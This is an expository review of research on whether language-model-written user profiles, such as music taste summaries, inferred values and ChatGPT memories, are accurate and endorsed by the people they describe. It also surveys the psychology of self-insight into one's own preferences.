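A second survey compared the labels with topics from a knowledge graph, a database of named things and the relations between them. Of the respondents, 57% preferred the language model's label, 20% rated the two equally, and the remaining 23% presumably preferred the older topics. The labels and topics were both readable, so this survey did not test opaque weights either.

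Wang and colleagues also ran a live experiment for more than 30 days, in which the platform used such labels to find videos to recommend. Watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Both gains were statistically significant and, on a platform this large, commercially important. They don't validate the survey ratings, because the live system grouped videos by how they look and sound, while the survey grouped them by meaning, and nobody compared a user's rating of a label with what that user watched.

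The live experiment offers some evidence on whether a good description of a person is also a good prediction. For each interest it summarised, the model also proposed new topics, beyond the person's history, that they might enjoy. When shown a video found through these proposals, people were 13.6% more likely to watch it than one found through the summaries. Selection probably explains some of the difference, because the platform showed the proposed videos about 41% less often and may have picked only the most promising.

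### A questionnaire against a month of chats

In *AI and My Values*, people chose between their own description of themselves and one that a language model had inferred. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) recruited 20 people aged 20 to 29 through personal and professional networks. Participants chatted for about a month with "Day", a companion chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4, and sent it an average of 159 messages each. Day's instructions called for friendly conversation and did not mention values.

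Participants also completed a standard 57-item questionnaire that scores 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. A language model answered the same items for each person, using only the chats. In a later interview, participants saw two unlabelled charts, one from each set of answers, and picked the one that represented their values better. Fifteen of the 20 picked the chart of their own answers, and five picked the model's. If everyone had picked at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

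Several who picked the questionnaire chart said that Day had seen too little of them. One said she had shown it only small parts of herself. Those who picked the other chart often found fault with their own questionnaire answers. One had misread some of the questions about leadership. Another thought that Koreans, herself included, tend to choose the middle of a scale, and said she might answer more like the model if she took the questionnaire again. A third noticed that the model did best on the items he had found most ambiguous.

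The questionnaire chart was the participants' own account of themselves, so those who picked it were largely agreeing with what they had already said. The 75% does not measure accuracy, because the study did not compare either chart with how participants behaved.

Chance could also account for much of the match between the two sets of answers. On the six-point scale, 63.6% of the model's answers fell within one point of the participant's, but two people answering at random would be that close 44% of the time. For one of the values, freedom to develop one's own ideas, the answers were within a point of each other about 75% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Presumably almost everyone in this group rated that value highly, so a model could give everybody a high score and be nearly right each time without having learned anything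 about them.

In a separate task with better controls, participants rated four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The model wrote one answer from the person's chats, one from their questionnaire scores, one from random values and one as their opposite. Across the types of question, the answers from chats averaged 4.8 to 5.0, those from the questionnaire 4.5 to 4.9, and the opposites 2.3 to 3.1. Participants could therefore tell an imitation of themselves from their opposite. But the answers from random values averaged about 3.5, the middle of the scale, partly because they were agreeable and general enough to suit many people.

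### When the explanation changes the person's mind

After the blind choice, participants could read the model's reason for each of its 57 answers, and some revised their view of themselves. One man had given the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2, because the subject had never come up in his chats. When he read this, he decided the model was right, saying "I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues describe his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. A month of small talk that never mentions national security is very weak evidence that someone doesn't care about it.

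Other participants resisted the model's inferences. One had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, which the model took as a sign that wealth mattered little to him, and he found the connection forced. Several worried that a smooth explanation could persuade them of a position they don't hold. Yun and colleagues recommend explanations that also give the case against an inference and show how uncertain it is.

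For some participants, then, reading the reasons changed how they saw themselves, and so changed what they compared the profile with. The blind choice between charts is less affected by this because participants made it before they read the reasons.

### Accurate statements that people don't value or want

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a system that writes statements about users based on their activity. The paper notes that the system could score well with correct but worthless statements, such as that someone is using a computer. In its test, 18 people let the system process their last 200 emails and then marked 30 statements as correct or incorrect: ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions that made less use of earlier emails.

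Participants judged 76% of the full system's statements correct, compared with 73% and 74% for the simpler versions, which is no real difference. But when they ranked the statements against each other, the full system won 62% of its comparisons, while the simpler versions won 46% and 42%. People evidently cared about something besides correctness, perhaps how specific or interesting a statement was. Wojtowicz and colleagues found something similar for films, where participants preferred profiles whose predictions were barely more accurate. That study measured accuracy from people's choices, however, whereas here participants judged it themselves.

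The participants also judged the system more generously overall than statement by statement. They rated its accuracy 6.47 out of 7 on average, even though they had marked roughly one statement in four as wrong. A service that only asks users whether their profile is accurate could easily miss that many errors.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) separated accuracy from acceptability more directly. The researchers interviewed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, who ran their exported conversations through a tool the researchers had built. The tool inferred things the users had not stated, such as personality traits, habits, interests and relationships. Each user rated about 12 inferences, for a total of 215. The users picked half of these because the inferences stood out to them, and the tool picked the other half as the most sensitive.

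Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, but they considered 23 of those 166 not worth storing. One woman agreed with a remark about how she plans things but could not see why anyone would want to know it. A participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work objected to it storing anything about family.

Participants were uncomfortable with 15 accurate inferences and 22 wrong ones. One of the accurate inferences was about gender identity and was drawn from a question about legal records. Average comfort was high, at about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. People were least comfortable with inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, which averaged 1.74 for comfort, against 4.82 for those that were neither.

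Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI platform itself, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Participants were most comfortable with inferences about their interests and least comfortable with those about relationships, so profiles of taste in films or music are probably among the easier ones to accept.

Because the inferences came from the researchers' tool, the results don't show what ChatGPT itself infers. The 77% figure also comes from a selection of striking and sensitive inferences, so a random sample might score higher or lower.

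### What the ratings were compared with

Three features would make these ratings easier to interpret: a decoy, an opaque profile for comparison, and a measure of accuracy based on behavior.

| Study | What people judged | Decoy | Opaque comparator | Behavioral measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sguerra and colleagues | Paragraphs about their musical taste | Yes, profiles of other listeners | No | Yes, recommendation of other tracks they had played |
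| Wang and colleagues | Labels for groups of videos they had watched | No | No, the knowledge-graph topics were readable | No, the live experiment was separate from the ratings |
| Yun and colleagues | Charts of their values and answers in their voice | Yes, opposite versions of both and answers from random values | No | No, only their own questionnaire answers |
| *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* | Statements inferred from their emails | No | No | No |
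| Monteiro and colleagues | Inferences from their ChatGPT conversations | No | No | No |

People can rate the recommendations that opaque weights produce, though they can't judge the weights directly. The Deezer researchers had the listening data to compare written profiles with opaque weights in this way, but they asked participants only about the text.

The other studies used no decoys, so their percentages have no baseline. A result of 77% is modest if people would accept half of the statements written about a stranger, but very good if they would accept only a tenth.

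### One-off events that become lasting traits

Language models seem too ready to infer what a person is like from a record of what they did, and complaints about this recur in nearly all of these studies. A Deezer employee estimated that a fifth of the time, the profiles picked out a genre the employee didn't care about, because of a single track or artist they had played a lot. Wang and colleagues list interests inferred from sporadic activity among the main errors, along with outdated interests. A ChatGPT user told Monteiro and colleagues that the tool had treated a single request as a habit, which is the same kind of mistake as the kebab.

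AI assistants that keep notes on their users routinely write profiles of them. ChatGPT's memory feature stores short statements about a user and applies them in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 of these memories, donated by 80 users, and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 95% of 7,051 memory updates. Most users therefore have a profile in words that they did not ask for, although they can read it and delete entries.

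Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had written, and they treat this as a sign that the memories represent the conversations faithfully. But the study did not ask users whether the memories were right. A memory can be grounded in what someone wrote and still describe them inaccurately, for example if it says they are anxious because of a remark from one bad evening.

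*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested whether five language models carry a user's remarks into the notes they write for their own later use. Each model handled an everyday chat, such as one about organising a garage or planning a dinner, in which the user made a passing remark that touched on anxiety, numbers or forms. Four of the models included the remark in their notes at least 99% of the time, and the fifth did so 78% of the time. When the chat contained no such remark, the notes mentioned these subjects in at most 5% of cases.

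The notes had much less effect on the models' later answers. The researchers checked whether these answers left out important information more often than after the same chat without the remark. The difference was clear for only one model, DeepSeek. A user could rightly object to how such a note describes them, even if it hardly changed the answers.

Profiles also leave things out. One Deezer employee listened to a lot of reggae, but their profile didn't mention it. Another was sad to see no mention of carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they love but seldom stream because they don't know how to find good tracks. A profile without those genres might predict that person's next week of listening very well, but it wouldn't help them find that music.

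## Why can a profile be well liked and predict no better?

In the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people preferred profiles that predicted barely better than the alternatives. There are at least four possible reasons. Twenty choices may be too few to measure accuracy, and people may choose too inconsistently for any model to predict them well. People may also judge a profile by how it is written, or by comparing it with the person they would like to be.

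All four could be true at once, but each leads to a different expectation about what further data would show.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Too few choices to measure accuracy | Liking and accuracy correlate more strongly when each person makes more choices |
| People choose inconsistently | People who give the same answer when a pair comes up again are easier to predict, and accuracy levels off however many choices the model learns from |
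| People judge style, length or flattery | Rewording a profile changes its rating but not its predictions |
| People judge the profile against who they want to be | Corrections lean towards admired traits, and the preferred profile predicts considered choices better than spontaneous ones |

### Twenty choices are too few to score one person

Suppose a model would predict 60% of someone's choices correctly in the long run. On 20 choices it gets 12 right on average, but scores of 10 or 14 are common. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the long-run figure, is

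√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points.

(This treats the 20 tests as independent. In leave-one-out testing they aren't quite, because the fitted models share most of their data.)

The real differences between people may well be smaller than that. If long-run accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, most people fall between 50% and 70%. The reliability of the score, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people, is then

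5² / (5² + 11²) ≈ 0.17.

The other 83% is luck. Ratings of profiles are noisy too, since the same person might give a different answer tomorrow. A formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 shows how much these two sources of noise weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy × reliability of endorsement)

If the true correlation between liking and accuracy is 0.5, and the reliabilities are 0.17 for accuracy and 0.7 for endorsement, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.17 × 0.7) ≈ 0.17, so a fairly strong relationship would look weak. Even if liking followed accuracy perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about 0.35.

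All of these inputs are assumptions. The 60% is close to what Wojtowicz and colleagues found for simulated participants, but the 5 points, the 0.7 and the 0.5 are guesses. If people differed by 10 points instead of 5, the reliability would rise to about 0.45 and the observed correlation to 0.28. More choices per person would also help, though slowly:

| Choices per person | Standard error (points) | Reliability of accuracy | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.5 |
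|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 6.9 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

A study with 150 participants would have only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17, so if a reanalysis of the film data found no link between liking and accuracy within a group, the result would be inconclusive. Noise may also be part of why the Deezer study found only a weak link.

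In the film result, each person's gain from feedback is the difference between two models' scores on the same 20 choices. The paper's effect sizes imply that the measured gains had a standard deviation of roughly 9 to 13 points. If the true gains had a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability of the measured gains would be only about 0.05 to 0.12.

### Averages over 150 people are much less noisy

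Averaging scores across a group cancels out most of the luck. Under the same assumptions, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points (√(5² + 11²)), so the average of 150 of them has a standard error of 12/√150, or about 1 point. The standard errors for the average gains from feedback, calculated from the reported effect sizes, are similar, ranging from about 0.7 to 1.1 points across the four feedback groups. In the affirm-or-remove group for dilemmas, for instance, the tuned gain of 4.5 points was 0.39 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 11.5 points and the standard error was about 0.95.

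Noise could therefore hide a gain of one point in a group average, but probably not a gain of four. Whether noise can explain the film result depends on how large a gain we would expect given the participants' judgements.

In the group that only made choices, an accuracy advantage of 4.6 points (with the settings participants saw) accompanied an advantage of 2.17 points in the ratings of predictions. If roughly the same ratio holds in the other groups, the 0.70 rating points in the affirm-or-remove group for films would correspond to an accuracy gain of about 1.5 points. The measured gain was 0.1. If its standard error was about 0.7, as for the tuned figure, 1.5 is two standard errors away, which is unlikely but possible. In the choose-a-level group, the expected gain would be 1.1 points and the measured gain was 0.5, a difference that noise could easily explain.

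The rate may not carry over, because participants rated predictions on pairs chosen because the models disagreed on them. The two models in a feedback group also probably disagreed less often than the two in the choice-only group. If so, an even smaller gain in overall accuracy could have produced the same ratings. So the ratings of predictions may fit the accuracy figures better than they first seem to. No similar calculation is possible for the stronger preference between whole profiles, because the choice-only group didn't compare profiles.

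### Inconsistent choices limit every predictor

More choices per person would reduce the noise in the score, but they wouldn't make people consistent. If someone would pick film A over film B on 70% of evenings, the best possible model predicts A every time and is wrong 30% of the time.

Researchers can estimate this limit by asking the same question twice. If a person picks A with probability p, the chance of getting the same answer both times is p² + (1 − p)². Suppose people repeat their answer 80% of the time. If every pair is equally hard for them, p is about 0.89, so the best possible accuracy is about 89%. If instead some pairs are certain and the rest are coin tosses, the best possible accuracy is 80%. Any other mixture gives a limit between the two. At a repeat rate of 70%, the limit is between 70% and 82%.

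Ratings have a similar limit, which recommender-system researchers call the "magic barrier". People who rate the same film twice often give it different scores. If each rating is a person's average opinion of the film plus a random error, a perfect model would predict the average opinion and still miss by the size of the error. A model that appears to do better has probably fitted the random errors.

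Wojtowicz and colleagues don't report asking anyone about the same pair twice, so we can't tell how close their models came to the limit. They also simulated people whose tastes lay entirely on the ten named dimensions. The model predicted only 56% to 65% of these people's choices without feedback and 62% to 64% with it, partly because the choices were noisy and partly because it had so few of them to learn from. Since the model got more than a third of the choices wrong even for people whose tastes fit it perfectly, low accuracy is weak evidence that a profile misdescribes someone.

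The wording of the question in the film experiment may have added to the inconsistency. Participants said which film they would rather watch "right now", which depends on mood and time of day as well as taste. An accurate profile of someone's general taste would therefore mispredict some choices, even though the person would have good reason to like it.

Inconsistency also shrinks the measured difference in accuracy between two profiles. If people depart from their usual taste at random on 20% of choices, each departure turns a correct prediction into a wrong one or the reverse. The gap between the profiles then falls to 60% of its size, so a true advantage of 3 points would appear as 1.8. This makes a real advantage harder to detect, but it doesn't make people prefer a profile that has no advantage.

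### Style, length and flattery

The best evidence that writing style affects ratings is that Llama's longer profiles scored higher in the Deezer study by Sguerra and colleagues, but the effect was small. The reported test statistics imply that the choice of model accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings, or somewhat more, since the analysis apparently included the decoys. Style could also differ a good deal between profiles by the same model, which this analysis would not detect.

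The participants' comments suggest that length has mixed effects. Some liked seeing artists they knew, but one complained that many profiles contained invented tracks or credited tracks to the wrong artist, and that this happened more often in longer, more detailed descriptions. Details seem to help when readers recognise them and hurt when readers know they are wrong. Readers cannot judge some details at all. One participant couldn't say whether the descriptions of countries were right because they didn't know where all their artists came from.

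Length and prose style can't explain the preference in the film experiment, because both profiles were bar charts in the same format. Flattery is harder to rule out. On the page for moral dilemmas, the five phrases ran from "downplay" to "prioritize", so people could read that they downplay moral integrity. Few would enjoy that, and those who gave feedback could delete or change the statement.

The preference for profiles with feedback was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas. If flattery were the main reason for it, it should probably have been stronger for dilemmas, where the labels carry more moral weight. This is only mild evidence against flattery, since the two experiments differed in other ways, including how heavily the profiles relied on feedback. A more direct check would be whether people delete "You downplay moral integrity" more often than "You prioritize moral integrity"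 when their choices support both equally well, but the paper doesn't report this.

### The person someone would like to be

People may also read a profile as a description of their ideals. Someone who mostly watches action films but wishes they watched more historical drama might prefer a profile that puts historical drama first, even though it would be worse at predicting what they watch tonight. They would like the profile because it matches what they wish they watched, not because the writing fooled them.

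There is little evidence for this. The clearest case is the Deezer employee whose profiles left out genres they love but seldom play. Another participant wanted to compare what they had declared with what they actually do, which at least shows they expected a difference.

When Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated the choose-a-level group for dilemmas with the settings participants saw, feedback raised accuracy by 5.7 points, compared with only 1.1 for real people. They suggest that real participants may systematically overstate or understate some dimensions. This pattern would appear if people claimed more integrity or less concern for money than their judgements reveal, or if they didn't know what drives their choices, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations. The gap was much smaller for films (1.2 points for simulated people and 0.5 for real ones), where people have less reason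 to present themselves well, though neither comparison is precise.

An aspirational profile should do better at predicting choices that people make in advance. Researchers could test this by asking participants which film they would rather watch now and which they would rather save for next month, then checking whether the preferred profile does relatively better on the second question.

### Predicted behavior or reflective endorsement

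So far, profiles have been judged by how well they predict a person's choices. But if choices are a poor guide to what the person wants, a profile they endorse could be right about those wants where a more predictive one is wrong.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that many algorithms predict behavior when the real goal is to learn a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, that the behavioral data don't record directly. Working backwards from the behavior to the mental state is an inversion problem. More data improve the prediction of behavior, but they don't solve the inversion problem without some account of how the mental state produces the behavior. Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which of the many differences between two options drove a choice, and they treat this question as one part of the inversion problem.

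The paper's main illustration is an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what someone eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to manage this by buying only a few small bags. Because every bag gets eaten, the pantry orders larger ones. Its predictions of what the owner will eat are excellent, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook. The feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the researchers accounted for the user's interest in the content. A second audit, in India, found the same pattern for Hindu users and their Muslim friends. Yet in a survey, users valued posts from both groups about equally. The paper's explanation is that people scroll and click with little thought, that quick reactions favor one's own group,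 and that the algorithm learns from those reactions. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more carefully, did not show the same pattern.

By this argument, a profile can score higher on held-out accuracy by capturing habits and impulses. In the pantry example, the owner would endorse "likes Doritos, in small amounts", but "eats any quantity of Doritos" would predict better.

A person's endorsement of a profile can't be checked without other evidence. If a profile counts as accurate whenever its subject agrees with it, nobody can be mistaken about a profile or trust it too much. A flattering description would count as accurate if its subject believed it, and a company could improve its "accuracy" just by making its profiles more persuasive. The Facebook survey has this problem on a small scale, because people may say they value posts from both groups equally to avoid embarrassment.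 Two other pieces of evidence make the audit more convincing: the contrast with friend suggestions, and a laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, not as whatever people endorse. They concede that nobody can hope to measure "true preferences", and that automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones, particularly in familiar situations where people have practice. Ticking a box on a six-point scale can be as automatic as clicking on a post, so people may rate a profile without reflecting on it.

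Looking for behavior that reflects more thought is better than choosing one standard. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick actions, such as clicking, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end, and treating large differences as a warning that the quick action may mislead. They also propose asking a small sample of people what they want and using the answers to interpret everyone else's clicks. The pantry owner's preference for small bags would have shown in what they bought at the shop before the pantry took over. Preferences that people hold on reflection often affect their behavior in this way, and a profile that describes those preferences should predict that behavior. If a profile predicts neither quick nor slow choices, only its subject's approval counts in its favor.

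The inversion problem is also a weaker defence of the film profiles than of a social media feed that predicts clicks poorly. Participants in both experiments were answering survey questions and faced no immediate temptation, and the dilemmas asked for a considered opinion about which action was more ethical or understandable. They may have answered quickly, since the median film session, including 20 choices, lasted under ten minutes. But the choices and the ratings of profiles were both stated judgements, made within minutes of each other. The disagreement is more between what people say about particular cases and what they accept as a general description of themselves than between impulse and reflection.

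## How well do people know what drives their own choices?

A person who endorses a profile such as "loves suspense, isn't into family films" agrees with a claim about what drives their choices. That agreement is evidence for the claim only if the person can tell what drives their choices, an ability psychologists call self-insight. Experiments since the 1970s have led to very different conclusions about how much self-insight people have, largely because researchers asked about different kinds of influence. People are often wrong about incidental influences, such as where an item lay on a table, but are much better at reporting how heavily they weighed attributes they could see and compare.

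### Good reasons for choosing identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

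In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered apparently unrelated questions. Some pairs were cues for particular answers. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Almost none of them mentioned the word pairs as a reason, though nearly all could remember them. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

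People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. A group of 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The two versions had about the same emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact.

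Nisbett and Wilson give one explanation for both kinds of error. When people say why they did something, they judge which causes are plausible, but this feels to them like looking inward. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the people there may only have asked themselves why people generally enjoy parties and checked that none of their enemies were there. Their explanation may still be correct, if the plausible cause happens to be the real one. But in experiments on choice blindness, people even give reasons for choices they did not make.

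If this is right, outsiders should explain a person's judgements about as well as the person does. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on a candidate for a counselling job and rate her. The researchers varied five facts about the candidate, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. After rating her, the women said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how each fact would affect such ratings.

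For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. The readers' correlations were only −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the outsiders did about as badly on these three ratings. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same common theories. They also propose that later research treat a report as showing self-insight only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

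### Where the sceptical case is weaker

Many participants may have given correct reasons. In the detergent experiment, 10% of students would have given the expected answer without any cue, so about half of those who gave it would have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" could well have been the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson concede that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor being tested. They also concede that people in the stocking experiment may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

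The researchers had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which would normally make the results less representative. But they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report on, and that some of their statistical tests were inappropriate. When the critics reanalysed the job-application data, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to their own processes.

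The original correlations were very imprecise because each compared group averages across only five facts, which gave it five data points. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.14 would run from about −0.85 to 0.91, which is consistent with either almost no self-insight or a great deal. Averages also can't show whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her. According to Wikipedia's article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson himself accepted in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

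The point about plausibility still matters for readable profiles. Wojtowicz and colleagues built their dimensions from a language model's list of reasons why someone might prefer one film to another, so every dimension is a plausible reason. Suppose a person's choices partly depend on something that nobody would call a reason, such as which film appears on the left. The preference model can represent those choices only through humor, suspense and the other dimensions, or as noise. The person would probably explain the choices by the same dimensions. They might then endorse the profile because its dimensions match their own theory of why people choose films, even where that theory is wrong about them.

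### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

Judgement analysis is a fairer test of self-insight, because researchers ask people about factors they had good reason to consider. A researcher might describe 60 flats by size, kitchen quality and quietness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and ask someone to rate every flat. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × size + b₂ × kitchen + b₃ × quietness

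Next, the person states their own weights, for instance by dividing 100 points among the three attributes. The researcher rescales both sets of weights so that each adds up to 1, and compares them.

Suppose the fitted weights are 0.60 for size, 0.30 for the kitchen and 0.10 for quietness, and the person states 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The person ranks the three features correctly, and the correlation between the two sets of weights is 0.95. But the person understates the weight of size by a third, which can reverse a prediction. Flat A is larger than flat B by 0.3, while B has a better kitchen by 0.2 and is quieter by 0.5. With the fitted weights, A wins by 0.18 to 0.11. With the stated weights, B wins by 0.195 to 0.12. A high correlation shows that people know roughly what matters to them, but they may still misjudge a close choice.

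The early studies mostly tested professionals. Clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality-test scores, and stockbrokers assessed shares from indicators such as growth potential. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this work in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (1971) and concluded that self-insight was poor. Every study that allowed the comparison had found "serious discrepancies" between stated and fitted weights.

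Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that nearly all of these studies had found at least some agreement, since they knew of very little other evidence that people could report such influences accurately. They attributed the agreement to training. A psychologist who has learned that a high score on the schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness can state that rule without observing their own thinking. To rule out training, researchers would have to show that a stockbroker's stated weights match that stockbroker's judgements better than a colleague's stated weights do. Training is a less likely explanation for tastes in films, which people aren't formally taught, though they do pick up ideas about what makes a film good.

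A mismatch between stated and fitted weights can have causes other than poor self-insight. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that researchers are comparing two reconstructions, one inferred from a person's judgements and one that the person describes. Either can be wrong. If most of the large flats in the sample also have good kitchens, it is hard to tell from the regression which attribute the person cares about. And someone may know that size matters most to them but not how many of 100 points to give it.

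### Picking one's own weights out of a line-up

People who look at a profile only have to recognise whether it is theirs, which may be easier than stating their own weights. In studies by Reilly and Doherty (1989, 1992), people tried to pick out their own statistically inferred weights from those of others. Of the early research, these studies come closest to showing people a profile made of weights.

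*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* describes a similar test with 32 British family doctors. Each doctor stated a prescribing policy, and the researchers derived another statistically from the doctor's judgements. The doctors then tried to pick out their own policies from sets that also contained their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the statistical ones.

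This result is more encouraging for opaque weights than it may look. If the doctors had known only their official reasons, they should have recognised their own statements more easily than a statistical summary of their behaviour. But the comparison doesn't show that they recognised either one well. If they often failed to recognise even their own statements, the task may have tested their memory or their ability to read such summaries more than their self-insight.

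A sample of 32 doctors could also be too small to detect a sizeable difference. If each doctor made one choice of each kind and got about half of them right, the difference between the two success rates would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The test would then miss a true difference of 20 points more often than not.

The difficulty of such a test depends on the other policies in the set. Doctors who follow the same guidelines may have nearly identical policies, so even a doctor with perfect self-insight could confuse them. The random decoys in the Deezer study were probably too easy to reject, but decoys must also differ enough from a person's own profile to lead to different choices.

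### A hundred choices and nine attributes

The best recent evidence on stated weights suggests that people have much more self-insight. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. A table described each pair of options by nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic for homes, or the quality of the plot and the dialogue for films. The film choices had a small real consequence, because participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

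The researchers then fitted several models to each person's choices. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up, but that model was the best fit for only 40% of participants. The others seemed to simplify the task, for instance by using a single attribute or giving equal weight to everything they cared about. Fitting the standard model to these people's choices can make accurate self-reports look wrong.

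For each participant, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine stated weights and the nine fitted ones, and then averaged these correlations.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
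| Average for each person's three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Share who reported their method of choosing correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the participants in the two home studies relied on a single attribute, so they could score a perfect correlation just by naming it. The third row of the table excludes these people, and the correlations fall only slightly. The fourth row is a test of whether people merely knew which attributes they had ignored. The correlations for homes remain high, but the one for films drops to 0.42, so people had a less precise idea of how they had ranked the film attributes that mattered most to them.

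These results would have surprised most specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure.

The researchers also applied Nisbett and Wilson's proposed standard. They showed new participants all the choices that one earlier participant had made and paid them according to how accurately they described that person's weights. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the original participants' for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (about 0.32). People therefore knew something about their own weights that an attentive outsider couldn't work out from their choices. This doesn't prove that they observed their own thinking, because they may have remembered similar decisions or had an accurate theory about themselves ("I'd hate a small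 home").

Either source would help a preference model. Observers who had seen the participants' choices still did worse than the participants, so people don't seem to learn their tastes only by watching what they choose. Their corrections to a profile can therefore add information to the choices the system already has. This fits the learning curves of Wojtowicz and colleagues, in which feedback improved predictions most when the system had data on only a few choices. But Morris and colleagues treated the fitted weights as the correct answer, so if a participant's account of their priorities was more accurate than the weights, the analysis would count the difference as the participant's mistake.

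### Why a film profile may be harder to judge

The setting and the instructions probably helped participants. The tables named every attribute and showed how the two options compared on it. Participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes presented less explicitly.

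In the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants saw a text description of each film and had to imagine how much suspense or emotional depth it offered. Films produced the lowest correlation even with an explicit table, so 0.57 may be optimistic for profiles like these. But Morris and colleagues regard their figures as lower limits, because errors in the fitted models make accurate reports look less accurate than they are.

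Individuals also varied widely in accuracy, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, since each person's correlation comes from only nine attributes. None of the questionnaires and tests participants took, including a standard questionnaire about self-reflection and insight, predicted who would be accurate. People who feel they know themselves well therefore don't seem to report their weights any better, and a company shouldn't trust a profile more because its owner is sure it fits.

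A student thesis on food choices (Farber, 2026) found that people had almost no insight into what drove their choices. In the study, 471 people made 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and also ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, hardly more than the 11.1% expected by chance.

The number of choices could explain part of the gap between the two studies. In simulations, Morris and colleagues found that measuring weights accurately took about 100 choices per person, and Farber had 27. But noise alone would have to be extreme to make good self-insight look almost like chance. People may also have ranked the attributes they think should matter in food, such as its nutritional value, above those that made them want to eat it.

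### Putting reasons into words can change the preference

Asking people to explain a preference may change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who did not.

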